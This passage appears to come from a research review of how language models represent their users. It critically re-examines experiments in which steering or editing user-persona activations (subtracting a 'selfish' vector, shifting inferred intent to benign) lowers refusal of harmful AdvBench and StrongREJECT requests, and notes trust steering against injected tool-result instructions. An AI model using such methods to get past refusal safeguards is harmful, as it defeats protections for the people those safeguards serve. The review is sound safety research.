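| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Some beliefs were much easier to change than others. Edits to the models' beliefs about the user's trust in AI and tolerance of AI errors succeeded at least 86% of the time in all three models, but edits to Qwen's belief about the user's continent succeeded only 18% of the time.

The comparison with raw steering is uneven because B was trained to change answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question that the flip rate measures, while the raw steering vectors had no such training. B may therefore have partly learned to influence which letter the model picks, without changing a belief that the model uses elsewhere.

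An edit's effects on other behaviour are better evidence. Holmov and colleagues show a few cases in which an edit changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. In a separate experiment, shifting the user's inferred intent towards benign lowered Llama's refusal rate.

### Edits that change more than their target

When the researchers edited one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other 12 also changed in 37% of cases on average, compared with 78% for the targeted attribute. The 37% is nearly three times the rate at which a random vector flipped a targeted attribute. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a model that comes to represent a user as poorer might also revise its guess about the user's education. But even reasonable changes make an experiment harder to interpret, because an edit meant to change income may affect an answer through some other attribute.

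Yan and colleagues tested this sort of selectivity with conversations that contained cues to two attributes, such as race and gender. For Llama-3-8B, they compared the shift in activations caused by both cues with the shifts caused by each cue alone. The combined shift was roughly 0.84 times the race shift plus 0.80 times the gender shift, so both cues left a trace in the activations. The effect on film recommendations was further below the sum of the separate effects, with a combined change 28% to 38% smaller than that sum across the models they tested.

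They then tried to suppress one cue and leave the other alone, using a variable-strength form of projecting out:

new h = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, this edit removes the component along v exactly. The researchers went up to α = 5, which multiplies the component by −4. This reverses and enlarges the signal, so the effects at that strength don't show what happens when the signal is absent. On Qwen3-8B, in conversations with race and age cues, the edit lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by about 13 percentage points. Editing along a random direction changed almost nothing.

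The edits were seldom selective. Recommendations associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and in 3 of those 7, recommendations associated with the other attribute stayed the same. The clearest success was on Mistral-7B, where recommendations of gender-associated films fell by 17 points and those of race-associated films hardly changed. On Qwen, recommendations of race- and age-associated films both fell, by 13 and 10 points, even though the researchers had first removed the overlap between the two directions. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still detect the attribute after the edits, so the information may have remained in the model without affecting the recommendations.

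### How the measured belief depends on the method

In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues put sentences such as "Hi! I don't have much money" before ordinary tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new tasks with the same kind of introduction. On natural conversations, where they were judged against the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43 across the three models, not far above the chance level of 0.34.

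Probes trained on beliefs from natural conversations transferred better. On Llama, they scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit sentences, which were not in their training data. On Qwen, they scored 0.58 on the explicit sentences.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that stating an attribute can create a different representation from the one that forms in a natural conversation. That may be true, but their data with stated attributes had only four fixed phrasings for each value, and the training and test sets used different tasks but the same phrasings. A probe could therefore reach 0.99 by recognising a handful of sentences. The experiment is a good reason to distrust probes trained this way, but weaker evidence that models represent stated and inferred identities differently.

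Holmov and colleagues looked for each model's *default user* by averaging all its user vectors, which were very similar to one another. In all three models, the probes decoded this average as a male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign user. The probes assigned high confidence only to "benign" (0.98).

But when Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. So Llama-3.1-8B can seem to assume its user is a man or a woman, depending on the method. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the average also depends on which conversations went into it. The model probably does not have one default user regardless of what it is doing.

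Even small changes to the multiple-choice questions affected the models' answers. On average across the attributes, 72% to 78% of the versions of a question produced the majority answer, depending on the model. For the user's intent, 92% to 95% did. Intent was therefore the most stable of the measured beliefs, which makes it a better candidate for steering than most.

Holmov and colleagues also found that the three models arrange their users in similar ways. They rotated one model's 128-dimensional space to line up with another's, then transferred user vectors in cases where the two models held different beliefs. The receiving model's probe returned the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation. This result shows that the vectors are partly compatible, but it doesn't show that the receiving model would act on a transferred belief. Some of the similarity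 may come from training all the maps on the same questions and conversations.

### Reading without a list of attributes

All these methods require researchers to decide in advance which attributes to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train one copy of a model, the *verbalizer*, to describe an activation in words, and another, the *reconstructor*, to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, so nobody has to specify what the description should mention. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions still included users' gender or occupation when these could be inferred from the context.

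In one case, the method revealed a belief the researchers had not thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. A mention of vodka in the user's message did not seem to be the cause, because references to Russian appeared before it and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language.

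Researchers can also edit a description, reconstruct activations from the old and new versions, and use the difference as a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this to make Opus 4.6 end a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", and succeeded about half the time. Their editing examples concern rhymes and rewards, not beliefs about the user.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the training goal itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does, much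 as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reduced the growth of false claims during training by modelling the whole range of activations that would fit a description. This makes the descriptions more accurate but doesn't fully answer Šekrst and Geld's objection.

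In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such descriptions reveal more than a model will report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of blog authors and the native language of essay writers. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when reading descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when reading the text itself. This suggests that its activations contain information about a writer that it doesn't use when asked. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the descriptions would add less there. The test also used people who had written documents, not users in a conversation.

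All three kinds of reader might infer things about the user that the activations do not represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer their method to asking the model a follow-up question, because the question may prompt the model to infer something new. But they concede that a verbalizer could also draw inferences that go beyond the activation. The same applies to Choi and colleagues' decoder and to the second copy in Belief Self-Distillation, since each is a complete language model. As in the miso soup conversations, the activations might then represent only a topic, and the belief about the user would form when the question was asked.

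One way to check would be to give these readers conversations in which the miso soup belongs to the user's neighbour, using the same idea as the sentence about George's friend's car. None of the three groups seems to have tried this.

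## Does steering the represented user change refusal more than stating an identity?

Much of the interest in how user representations affect refusal comes from a 2024 experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues on Llama 2 13B chat, the model the Harvard group used for its dashboard. The experiment either told the model what sort of person the user was or steered its activations to represent that sort of person, then counted how many harmful requests it answered. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that steering the user persona works better than stating it, and better than trying to control refusal directly. Their data do show that steering affects refusal. The evidence for the two comparisons is much weaker, because the difference between steering and stating the persona was small, and they tested direct control of refusal with only one weak steering vector.

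### Two ways to give the model the same user

The test requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 500 openly harmful requests. Llama refused all the originals, so they could not show whether some users make it more cautious. The researchers had another language model rewrite the requests to sound less suspicious, and held back 100 of the new versions for testing. With no stated identity and no steering, Llama answered 39 of the 100. The rewriting had made nine or ten of the 100 harmless, and Llama answered all of those and about a third of the rest.

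The researchers tested four traits they call prosocial (curious, altruistic, power-avoidant and law-abiding) and their opposites (close-minded, selfish, power-seeking and unlawful). They also tested attitudes to AI, some demographic groups and, as a control, a preference for coffee over tea.

For each persona, a language model wrote about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for the curious user. To state an identity, the researchers put these statements in front of the request. To build a steering vector, they turned each statement into a yes-or-no question, filled in each answer in turn, and recorded the activations:

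v = mean(activation after the answer that fits the persona − activation after the opposite answer)

They then gave the model the request without any statements, and either added v to every token's activation at one layer or subtracted it. They tried every second layer from 5 to 39 and chose layer 13, where steering produced the most answers.

One test request was for a blog post on the benefits of a restrictive diet and exercise regimen. Llama refused both when the prompt contained the selfish statements and when the researchers added the selfish vector. When they subtracted the vector, Llama wrote the post.

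To check whether the vectors changed Llama's view of the user, the researchers had it complete a sentence addressed to the user, "The statement that you exhibit selfish characteristics is", and compared the scores for "true" and "false". Adding a vector generally favoured "true" and subtracting it favoured "false". They plotted the results for twelve personas, but not for the close-minded user or the coffee drinker.

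Another language model judged whether Llama was willing to answer. In a separate experiment in the same paper, where models answered from their early layers, three people rated each answer. Adding the judge as a fourth rater lowered agreement from an already modest 0.415 to 0.378. About half of the pairs of raters then included the judge, so its agreement with a person was probably about 0.34, not much worse than between two people. These ratings don't show how well the judge handled steered answers. Random errors by the judge would mostly make the differences between conditions look smaller, but if it was more lenient towards the slightly odd text that steering can produce, it could also create a difference.

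### Response rates for stated and steered users

This table shows how many of 100 requests Llama answered. The baseline is 39. The last two rows show attempts to control refusal directly, without mentioning the user.

| Persona or behaviour | Stated in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Power-avoidant | 39 | 41 | 35 |
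| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Close-minded | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Power-seeking | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 42 | 45 | 40 |
| Refusing requests | 25 | 32 | 42 |
| Fulfilling requests | 38 | 39 | 33 |

Subtracting the selfish vector produced the highest response rate, 53%, which is 14 percentage points above the baseline of 39%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report this as "+35%", a change relative to the baseline (14 extra answers divided by 39 is about 0.36). Their figure of 7.7% for subtracting the refusal vector is also relative, and amounts to three extra answers.

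Steering does more than stating an identity to make Llama answer, but stating does more to make it refuse. The best steered persona produced 53 answers, compared with 46 for the best stated one. When the user claimed to be unlawful, answers fell from 39 to 13, the largest change in the table, whereas adding the unlawful vector lowered them only to 32. On average, the four antisocial identities produced 23.5 answers when stated and 29 when steered.

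For the four prosocial traits, the averages are 39.5 when stated and 39 when steered, both practically equal to the baseline. All of steering's advantage comes from subtracting antisocial vectors, which gave an average of 48. The researchers didn't test the matching prompts, in which a user denies a trait (for example, "I am not a selfish person").

Subtracting the selfish vector gave 53 answers and adding the altruistic one gave 38, even though the two edits should mean roughly the same thing. The researchers suggest that language models may represent opposite concepts asymmetrically. The way they built the vectors may also contribute. The answer that fits a persona is always "Yes", so each vector may contain the difference between saying yes and saying no as well as the trait.

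Averaging over the eight traits gives a rough idea of how large each part might be:

| | Vectors added | Vectors subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Edit makes the user more prosocial | 39 | 48 |
| Edit makes the user more antisocial | 29 | 35 |

Changing the meaning from antisocial to prosocial produces about 11 more answers. Subtracting a vector instead of adding it produces about 7.5 more, although this shouldn't matter if the vectors contained only the traits. The coffee vector has the opposite effect, with 45 answers when added and 40 when subtracted, so the "Yes" explanation is far from certain. Still, some of the 53 may have nothing to do with selfishness.

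### Does the model distrust self-declared virtue?

Claiming to be selfish or unlawful made Llama refuse more, but claiming to be altruistic or law-abiding did not make it refuse less. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculate that the model discounts users' claims of virtue more than their admissions of fault. This is plausible, since someone planning a fraud has more reason to claim to be honest than to claim to be a criminal. It would also explain why steering might work better, because a vector changes the represented user without adding a claim that the model could discount.

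The steering results don't fit this explanation well, however. If disbelief were the only thing keeping users who say they are altruistic from getting more answers, adding the altruistic vector should have helped. It gave 38 answers, the same number as the statements did. The power-avoidant and law-abiding vectors gave 41 and 38. Llama may represent the user as altruistic without this changing its refusals much. Or the altruistic vector may be a poor one, in which case the comparison is only weak evidence about trust.

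The researchers find further support in the harmless requests. Llama answered all of them without any intervention and with most of the steering vectors. According to the published version, it answered about 90% when the user claimed to be altruistic or law-abiding, and 80% when the user claimed to avoid power. But there were only nine or ten harmless requests, so 90% means a single refusal. When the user claimed to be a coffee drinker, Llama gave 42 answers overall, so a long list of statements about oneself doesn't seem to provoke refusals by itself.

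The unlawful statements had a much clearer effect, reducing the share of harmless requests that Llama answered to about 30%. Roughly six of the 26 lost answers were to harmless requests. When the researchers added the unlawful vector instead, Llama still answered every harmless request, so the two interventions do not put the model in the same state. Perhaps a hundred unlawful statements make the model represent the user as a criminal much more strongly than the vector does. Or perhaps a prompt full of talk about breaking the law, like the word "burglary" in the lock example, makes refusal more likely whatever the model infers about the user.

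The revealed-belief questions that Choi and colleagues use could directly test whether a model treats users' statements about themselves as true. If the model discounts a user's claim to be altruistic, its answers should show that it does not treat the user as altruistic. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran their true-or-false check only on steered models, so they did not measure how far Llama treated the statements as true.

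### How much of the difference could be chance?

The lead of the best steered persona over the best stated one is 7 points on 100 requests. If we treat the two rates as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.53 × 0.47 / 100 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The standard error is as large as the difference. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly −7 to +21 points, so the data are compatible with stating an identity being somewhat better or steering being much better.

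This calculation slightly understates the evidence, because both conditions used the same 100 requests. We should therefore compare only the requests that got an answer in one condition but not the other. Suppose Llama answered 7 requests only under steering and none only under the stated identity. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a one-sided split would be about 1.6%. The chance is 3.9% for a split of 8 to 1 and 6.5% for 9 to 2. The lead would therefore pass the usual 5% threshold only if Llama answered at most one request solely under the stated identity. The paper gives only totals, so we can't tell whether this happened, but it seems unlikely for two such different interventions.

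The comparison also favored steering because its best rate was chosen from 16 (eight traits with two signs each), while the best rate for stated identities was chosen from 8. If every condition had the same true rate and varied independently, this alone would put the best steered rate almost 2 points ahead on average. The researchers also chose the layer by its success rate, apparently on the same requests, and did no similar tuning of the prompts. They used one layer for all personas, which limits the bias, and cite earlier work in which layer 13 also worked well for steering Llama 2 13B. A fairer test would have chosen both the layer and the wording on other requests.

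Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe several of the persona effects as significant, but the paper's only table of significance tests covers how much success varied between layers, not whether the response rates differed.

Some of the effects are too large to be due to chance. Llama answered 23 requests with the selfish vector added and 53 with it subtracted, a difference of 30 points with a 95% interval of about 17 to 43. The other three antisocial vectors changed the rate in the same direction, by 12 to 17 points. For the unlawful user, stating the identity had a larger effect than steering, by 19 points with an interval of about 8 to 30. This is the best-supported difference between stating and steering, and it is fairly secure.

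### The user who prefers coffee

The researchers used a preference for coffee as a control because it shouldn't affect whether someone gets help with a harmful request. But adding the coffee vector raised the response rate to 45, which is higher than the rate from adding any of the prosocial vectors and higher than the 42 from subtracting the refusal vector.

The added coffee vector's 6-point increase over the baseline could easily be chance, and so could the 3-point effect of the refusal vector and the 7-point effect of stated curiosity. If the increase is real, it suggests that some of the effect of any vector comes from disturbing the model or from how the researchers built the vector. The selfish vector leads the unsteered model by 14 points but the added coffee vector by only 8. It leads the subtracted coffee vector by 13, which is arguably the better comparison because both vectors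 are subtracted.

Another possible, more charitable explanation is that someone who chats about coffee may seem ordinary and friendly, so the model inferred a harmless user. The coffee vector would then be a weak version of the treatment rather than a neutral control. A random vector of equal length has no such meaning, but the experiment didn't include one.

Later work suggests that disturbing a model's activations can be enough to reduce refusals. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along random directions, its refusal rate fell from 98% to 87% on average. Their model, requests and steering strength differed from those behind the 2024 results, so we can't subtract those 11 points from the earlier figures. But this drop makes a 6-point rise from a vector about coffee much less surprising.

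### Was direct control a fair competitor?

In the abstract of *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that manipulating the user persona is more effective than "certain more direct attempts" to control refusal. On their project page, they drop this qualification and describe the method as more effective than directly controlling for refusal.

To steer refusal directly, the researchers used the same method as for the personas. A language model wrote 100 paraphrases of refusing to respond, such as "You do not see it fit to respond", and turned them into questions with "Yes" and "No" answers. The refusal vector is the difference between the activations for the two answers. The researchers built a separate vector for fulfilling requests.

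Building every vector the same way makes them easier to compare, but it may weaken direct control. The refusal vector captures the difference between saying yes and no to a question about refusing, which may not be what happens inside the model when it refuses. Adding this vector lowered the response rate only from 39 to 32, while putting the same statements in the prompt lowered it to 25. Adding the fulfilment vector had no effect.

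Arditi and colleagues instead chose their refusal direction for how well it controls refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which follows their procedure with slight changes, tests whether subtracting each candidate vector makes refusal words less likely on harmful requests, and whether adding it makes them more likely on harmless ones. A direction chosen this way is bound to be a stronger baseline than the one in the 2024 experiment.

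Ghandeharioun and colleagues mention the Arditi group's result, which had appeared online shortly before, among related work. They attribute the weakness of their own refusal vector to refusal being generally hard to steer, citing earlier research in which steering affected refusal less than other behaviours. But the Arditi group's method works well, so the questions seem a likelier cause. The experiment shows only that some persona vectors did better than this refusal vector, and even that is uncertain, because the 11-point gap (53 versus 42) has a 95% interval of about −3 to 25 points.

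The gap almost disappears in another part of the paper, where the researchers combined steering with *early decoding*. This method skips the later layers and produces the first token of the answer from an intermediate layer. They counted a request as answered if decoding from any layer after 13 led to an answer. Subtracting the selfish vector then gave 79 answers, the unlawful vector 78, and the refusal and coffee vectors 77 each. Counting a success at any layer raises all the rates, which may hide real differences. But a user's selfishness doesn't seem to influence refusals here any more than a preference for coffee does.

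### The signs change in Gemma

The researchers tried persona steering on only one other model, Google's Gemma 7B, and they call those results preliminary. They steered it at each odd layer from the fifth onwards and counted a request as answered if steering at any one of them produced an answer. This count can be high even if steering at each layer has little effect. In a hypothetical case where each of ten layers had an independent 10% chance of producing an answer, the request would count as answered about 65% of the time.

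| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 82% | 58% |
| Altruistic | 81% | 64% |
| Power-avoidant | 66% | 54% |
| Law-abiding | 64% | 54% |
| Close-minded | 55% | 71% |
| Selfish | 59% | 61% |
| Power-seeking | 79% | 58% |
| Unlawful | 71% | 71% |
| Favours AI | 81% | 63% |
| Opposes AI | 79% | 62% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 78% | 58% |
| Refusing requests | 64% | 73% |
| Fulfilling requests | 63% | 68% |

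The four prosocial vectors have the expected effect, producing more answers when added than when subtracted, and the close-minded vector also has its expected effect. But the selfish vector, the strongest in Llama, makes almost no difference in Gemma, and the unlawful vector makes none. The power-seeking vector changes the answer rate by 21 points in the wrong direction, and the fulfilment vector does so by 5 points. The researchers point out the power-seeking exception and the coffee vector, which changes the rate by 20 points.

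Vectors for favouring and opposing AI have nearly identical effects, which is hard to explain if the model is responding to the user's attitude. However, both vectors share the "Yes" answer. In Gemma, adding a vector usually raises the response rate regardless of the trait, while in Llama, subtracting one tends to raise it. A shared component unrelated to the user could explain much of both patterns, though the two models would have to respond to it in opposite ways.

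The Gemma results also don't allow a comparison between stating an identity and steering, because they include no stated identities and no response rate for the unsteered model.

### What newer comparisons of prompting and steering add

There is good evidence that prompting can beat steering on tasks other than refusal. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods bring a chosen concept into a model's answers. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, prompting did better than every steering method they tried.

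*Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that steering with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of features, can outperform simple baselines. This result depends heavily on tuning, because the method tries 20 steering strengths for each feature and keeps the one with the best score, while the prompts have no such setting to adjust. That is a reasonable way to measure the best steering can achieve, but it is less suitable for deciding which method is stronger in general. The choice of layer 13 in the Llama experiment raises the same problem.

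The closest test on safety changes the assistant persona instead of the user persona. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models 25 personalities built from the Big Five traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. They did this with a description in the system prompt, with a description plus five example dialogues, or with steering vectors for the traits. They then made about 380 harmful requests and had a safety classifier count the unsafe answers:

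| Model | Description | Description and examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

In Llama, steering produced far more unsafe answers than describing the persona in the prompt, but in the other three models it produced fewer. If the same holds for user personas, a result from a single Llama model could easily be reversed on Gemma or Qwen. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced fewer unsafe answers than the description when the steering vectors were at a quarter of their usual strength.

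The general question of which method is stronger is rather ill-defined, because a researcher can double a steering vector or give the model ten statements instead of a hundred, and there is no natural way to equate the two changes. Li and colleagues adjusted the steering until the personality was as noticeable in answers to harmless prompts as it was with prompting. The two methods could still have very different effects on safety. Llama with a conscientious and agreeable personality gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of harmful requests when prompted and 81.8% when steered. For another personality, prompting led to more unsafe answers than steering, 41.4% against 29.5%.

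If stating an identity and steering toward it give the model the same belief about the user but produce different refusal rates, at least one of them must be affecting refusal through something other than that belief. This comparison would be more informative than knowing which method has the larger effect, because it would show how much of the change in refusal comes from the model's representation of the user.

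No study of a newer model seems to have compared steering a user persona with stating it. Holmov and colleagues lowered refusal by steering the user's inferred intent, with random vectors and the user's gender as controls, but did not test whether stating the same intent would lower refusal as much. Zhong and Li steered the assistant's persona rather than the user's. The claim that steering a user persona changes refusal more than stating it still rests on results from Llama 2 13B on 100 requests.

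A replication would need to match the two methods by what the model infers about the user, and tune both on requests outside the test set. It would also need users who deny a trait as well as users who claim one, steering with random vectors for comparison, and a much larger test set. With independent samples and response rates near 50%, it would take about 800 requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 percentage points. Testing both methods on the same requests would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how often their results differ on the same request.

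## Which beliefs about the user change refusal?

The experiment on Llama 2 steered personality traits such as selfishness, and even steering a preference for coffee may have had some effect on refusals. In a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, Holmov and colleagues edited the model's beliefs about whether the user means harm and whether the user is a man or a woman. Refusals fell much further when they edited the belief about intent. But in much of their training data, the model could infer intent only from the request itself, so the edit may have made the request seem less harmful without changing the model's view of the user.

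### Four beliefs along one axis

For four of their 13 user attributes, Holmov and colleagues examined the steering vector from one value to another:

- intent, from adversarial to benign
- the user's trust in AI, from sceptical to trusting
- tolerance of AI errors, from low to high
- interaction style, from hostile to conversational

Holmov and colleagues compared the vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The mean cosine across the three models was 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees. They conclude that the models represent all four attributes along a single axis, and suggest that the models use this axis to classify users and adjust how cautiously to respond.

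If so, the models conflate traits that are separate in people. A journalist who checks every claim a chatbot makes is sceptical and intolerant of errors but has no bad intentions. A model with only this axis would represent the journalist as partly adversarial.

There is a less interesting explanation in the training data, which mix ordinary chats with adversarial prompts. Suppose the average user vector is C for the chats and J for the adversarial prompts. Suppose also that chats make up a share p of the conversations with a "benign" user and a share q of those with an "adversarial" user. If we ignore the variation within each source, the intent vector is:

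mean(benign) − mean(adversarial) = [pC + (1 − p)J] − [qC + (1 − q)J] = (p − q)(C − J)

The other three vectors have their own values of p and q, but they all point along C − J as long as p is larger than q. The cosine between any two vectors would then be exactly 1, even if the model represented the four attributes quite differently within each source. A cosine of 0.91 could therefore mostly reflect the difference between ordinary chats and adversarial prompts. Computing the four vectors from the chats alone would show how much of the overlap remains.

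### Predicting and changing refusal

The researchers used only the intent vector in their refusal tests because the four vectors are so similar. They ran these tests only on Llama.

They first gave Llama 390 prompts from a published set of forbidden questions and recorded where each fell on the intent axis. A linear classifier using only that position predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse. Its AUC was 0.94, which means that if we pick one refused and one answered prompt at random, there is a 94% chance that the refused one lies further towards "adversarial". But the prompts all asked for different things, so we would expect the same result if the axis measured how harmful a request is rather than the user's intent.

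In the second test, the researchers kept the requests fixed and steered the model. They used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, counted refusals, and scored how specific the answers were.

| Edit | Refusal rate | Specificity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.86 |
| Intent, adversarial to benign | 62% | 3.30 |
| Gender, female to male | 87% | 2.06 |
| Random vector, mean of three | 87% | 2.66 |

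The intent edit lowered refusal by 36 percentage points, 25 more than random vectors did. This gap is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% interval would run from about 10 to 40 points even if there were only 60 requests. The specificity scores distinguish the intent edit from random vectors less clearly, because random vectors raised them more than half as much as the intent edit did.

Changing the model's belief about the user's gender had no more effect on refusal than a random vector. This is probably not because beliefs about gender are hard to edit, since in the earlier tests on Llama, edits to demographic beliefs changed the model's answers about the user 79% of the time on average, compared with 83% for safety-related beliefs. Gender is also arguably a better control than a random vector, because the researchers used the same trained map to edit gender and intent.

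In this test, inferred intent affected refusals and gender did not. The gender result is narrow, though, because the researchers shifted gender only from female to male, and refusals had almost no room to rise from a baseline of 98%. The refusal test included no other demographic attribute, such as age, income or education.

Llama still refused 62% of the requests after the intent edit, and with stronger steering the rate levelled off above zero. Holmov and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal depends on both the request and how the model represents the user. That is a natural reading, but the rate could also level off if the edit removed only some of the signals that a request is harmful.

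### The person or the request?

The beliefs about intent were inferred from the model's multiple-choice answers about the user. When the whole conversation is one adversarial prompt, it is the only evidence about the user, so a model that could rate requests but did not represent the users who sent them would still correctly answer "adversarial".

A model can reasonably infer bad intentions from a harmful request, as people do. But bad intentions and harmful requests then occur together throughout the data, so a vector computed from those data may represent both.

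Llama-3.1-8B represents the harmfulness of such prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes small classifiers that detect harmful content from the model's activations. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak, the collection that supplied Holmov and colleagues' adversarial prompts. A score of 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms.

The word "intent" can also be misleading in this research. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a single direction separates harmful from harmless instructions in 12 models, with a mean AUC of 0.982. The experiment doesn't vary who is asking, so "intent" here is a property of the instruction. The direction also depends on the method used to find it. Taking the largest values over all the tokens gave a direction 73 degrees from the one found using the activation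 at the last token. An intent direction is therefore one of several, and it may have little to do with the user.

Holmov and colleagues' edit changed Llama's answers to questions about the user's intent, but the edit may have only made the request seem harmless, which would also lead the model to infer a harmless user.

### How to separate them

A better experiment would combine the same requests with independent evidence about the user. Take the locksmith's apprentice and the burglar again, and let each ask either about the lock or for a bread recipe. This table gives invented scores on the "intent" axis, with higher scores meaning more adversarial:

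| User and request | If the axis tracks the request | If it tracks the user | If it tracks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice, bread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Apprentice, lock | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Burglar, bread | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Burglar, lock | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary chats are mostly like the first row and adversarial prompts are mostly like the last. The three possibilities give identical scores in those rows, so only the two middle rows can distinguish them. The burglar's request for a bread recipe is especially useful because a criminal record is a reason to worry about a question about locks, but not about a question about bread.

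The experiment could then test refusal in four steps:

1. Compute a user vector from pairs of conversations with the same request and different users.
2. Compute a request vector from pairs with the same user and different requests.
3. Remove from the user vector the part that lies along the request vector.
4. Steer with what remains, on new requests, and count refusals.

If refusals still changed more than they do with random vectors, the model's view of the person would be the likely cause. A further control would give the criminal record to the user's neighbour, as in the example where the car belongs to George's friend.

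*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, already contains some of the material for such a test. It pairs each question with a benign and a malicious motivation. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches is either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. The question's wording stays the same, but the motivation changes what the answer is for, so a malicious motivation makes both the user and the request more harmful. A cleaner test would give the model evidence about the user through their earlier, unrelated requests.

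Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closer to the crossed design in *Social Priors*. They used benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each task, and put five requests from the same fictional user before each version. These earlier requests implied either a prosocial or an exploitative purpose. The model then judged the user's intent and separately chose whether to help fully, help within limits, ask for clarification or refuse.

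They gave this test to four copies of Qwen3-32B, each fine-tuned on synthetic documents about the users of AI. One copy's documents said that users mostly exploit others. The other three copies' documents said that users mostly help others, pursue legitimate goals of their own, or just want to finish a task. An exploitative history made these three copies judge dual-use requests as having bad intent more often, by 26 to 29 percentage points. So these models use evidence about the person when the request is fixed, at least when asked to judge intent.

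The copy trained to expect exploitative users inferred bad intent in 78% of benign requests and 99% of dual-use ones. The user's history made no difference to its judgment of the dual-use requests, but the 99% rate left almost no room for one. Surprisingly, this model still gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, with an assistance score of 0.27 compared with 0.03. Its score for benign requests was only slightly lower than the original's, at 0.79 compared with 0.87.

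This shows that a model can attribute bad intent to a user without refusing. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the belief itself, because fine-tuning also raised the model's score on a test of manipulative and callous traits. The model may have helped because its own character had become worse.

### Steering how far the model trusts its user

Training a vector without any harmful requests also avoids the confusion. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) trained such a vector for the model's trust in its user, which is different from the user's trust in AI that Holmov and colleagues measured.

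The researchers had a language model write 2,000 everyday conversations in which the user makes a claim that the assistant can't verify, such as having a qualification or having completed a step. Each conversation has two possible replies. Both are helpful and neither refuses, but only the trusting reply relies on the claim. For each of six models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, the researchers trained one steering vector per layer so that adding them would make the trusting reply more likely and subtracting them would make the distrustful reply more likely.

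They then steered the models on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the user asks an AI agent to carry out a harmful task in several steps. Steering toward less trust lowered the harmful score in all six models, from 25.5% to 11.2% in Llama-3.1-70B. Steering toward more trust raised the score in most of the models and reduced refusals. The vectors can't have learned the difference between harmful and harmless requests from examples of each.

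The 11.2% comes from the strongest setting the researchers tried. At that setting, the models, especially the OLMo models, also did worse on the harmless versions of the tasks, so some of the drop may come from general caution or reduced ability. At half that strength, most models did the harmless tasks nearly as well as before and still had lower harmful scores. The harmful score measures how much of the task the agent carries out, not how often it refuses.

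It is also unclear whether the vectors change a belief about the user specifically. The researchers applied them both to the user's messages and to the results from the agent's tools, such as a list of bank transactions. In another benchmark, where tool results contain hidden malicious instructions, reducing trust lowered the attacks' success rate on Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 7.1%, although the instructions came from a third party and the user had done nothing wrong. This protection disappeared when the researchers steered only the user's messages. The vector therefore seems to change how much the model relies on whatever text it is applied to, whether or not a user wrote it.

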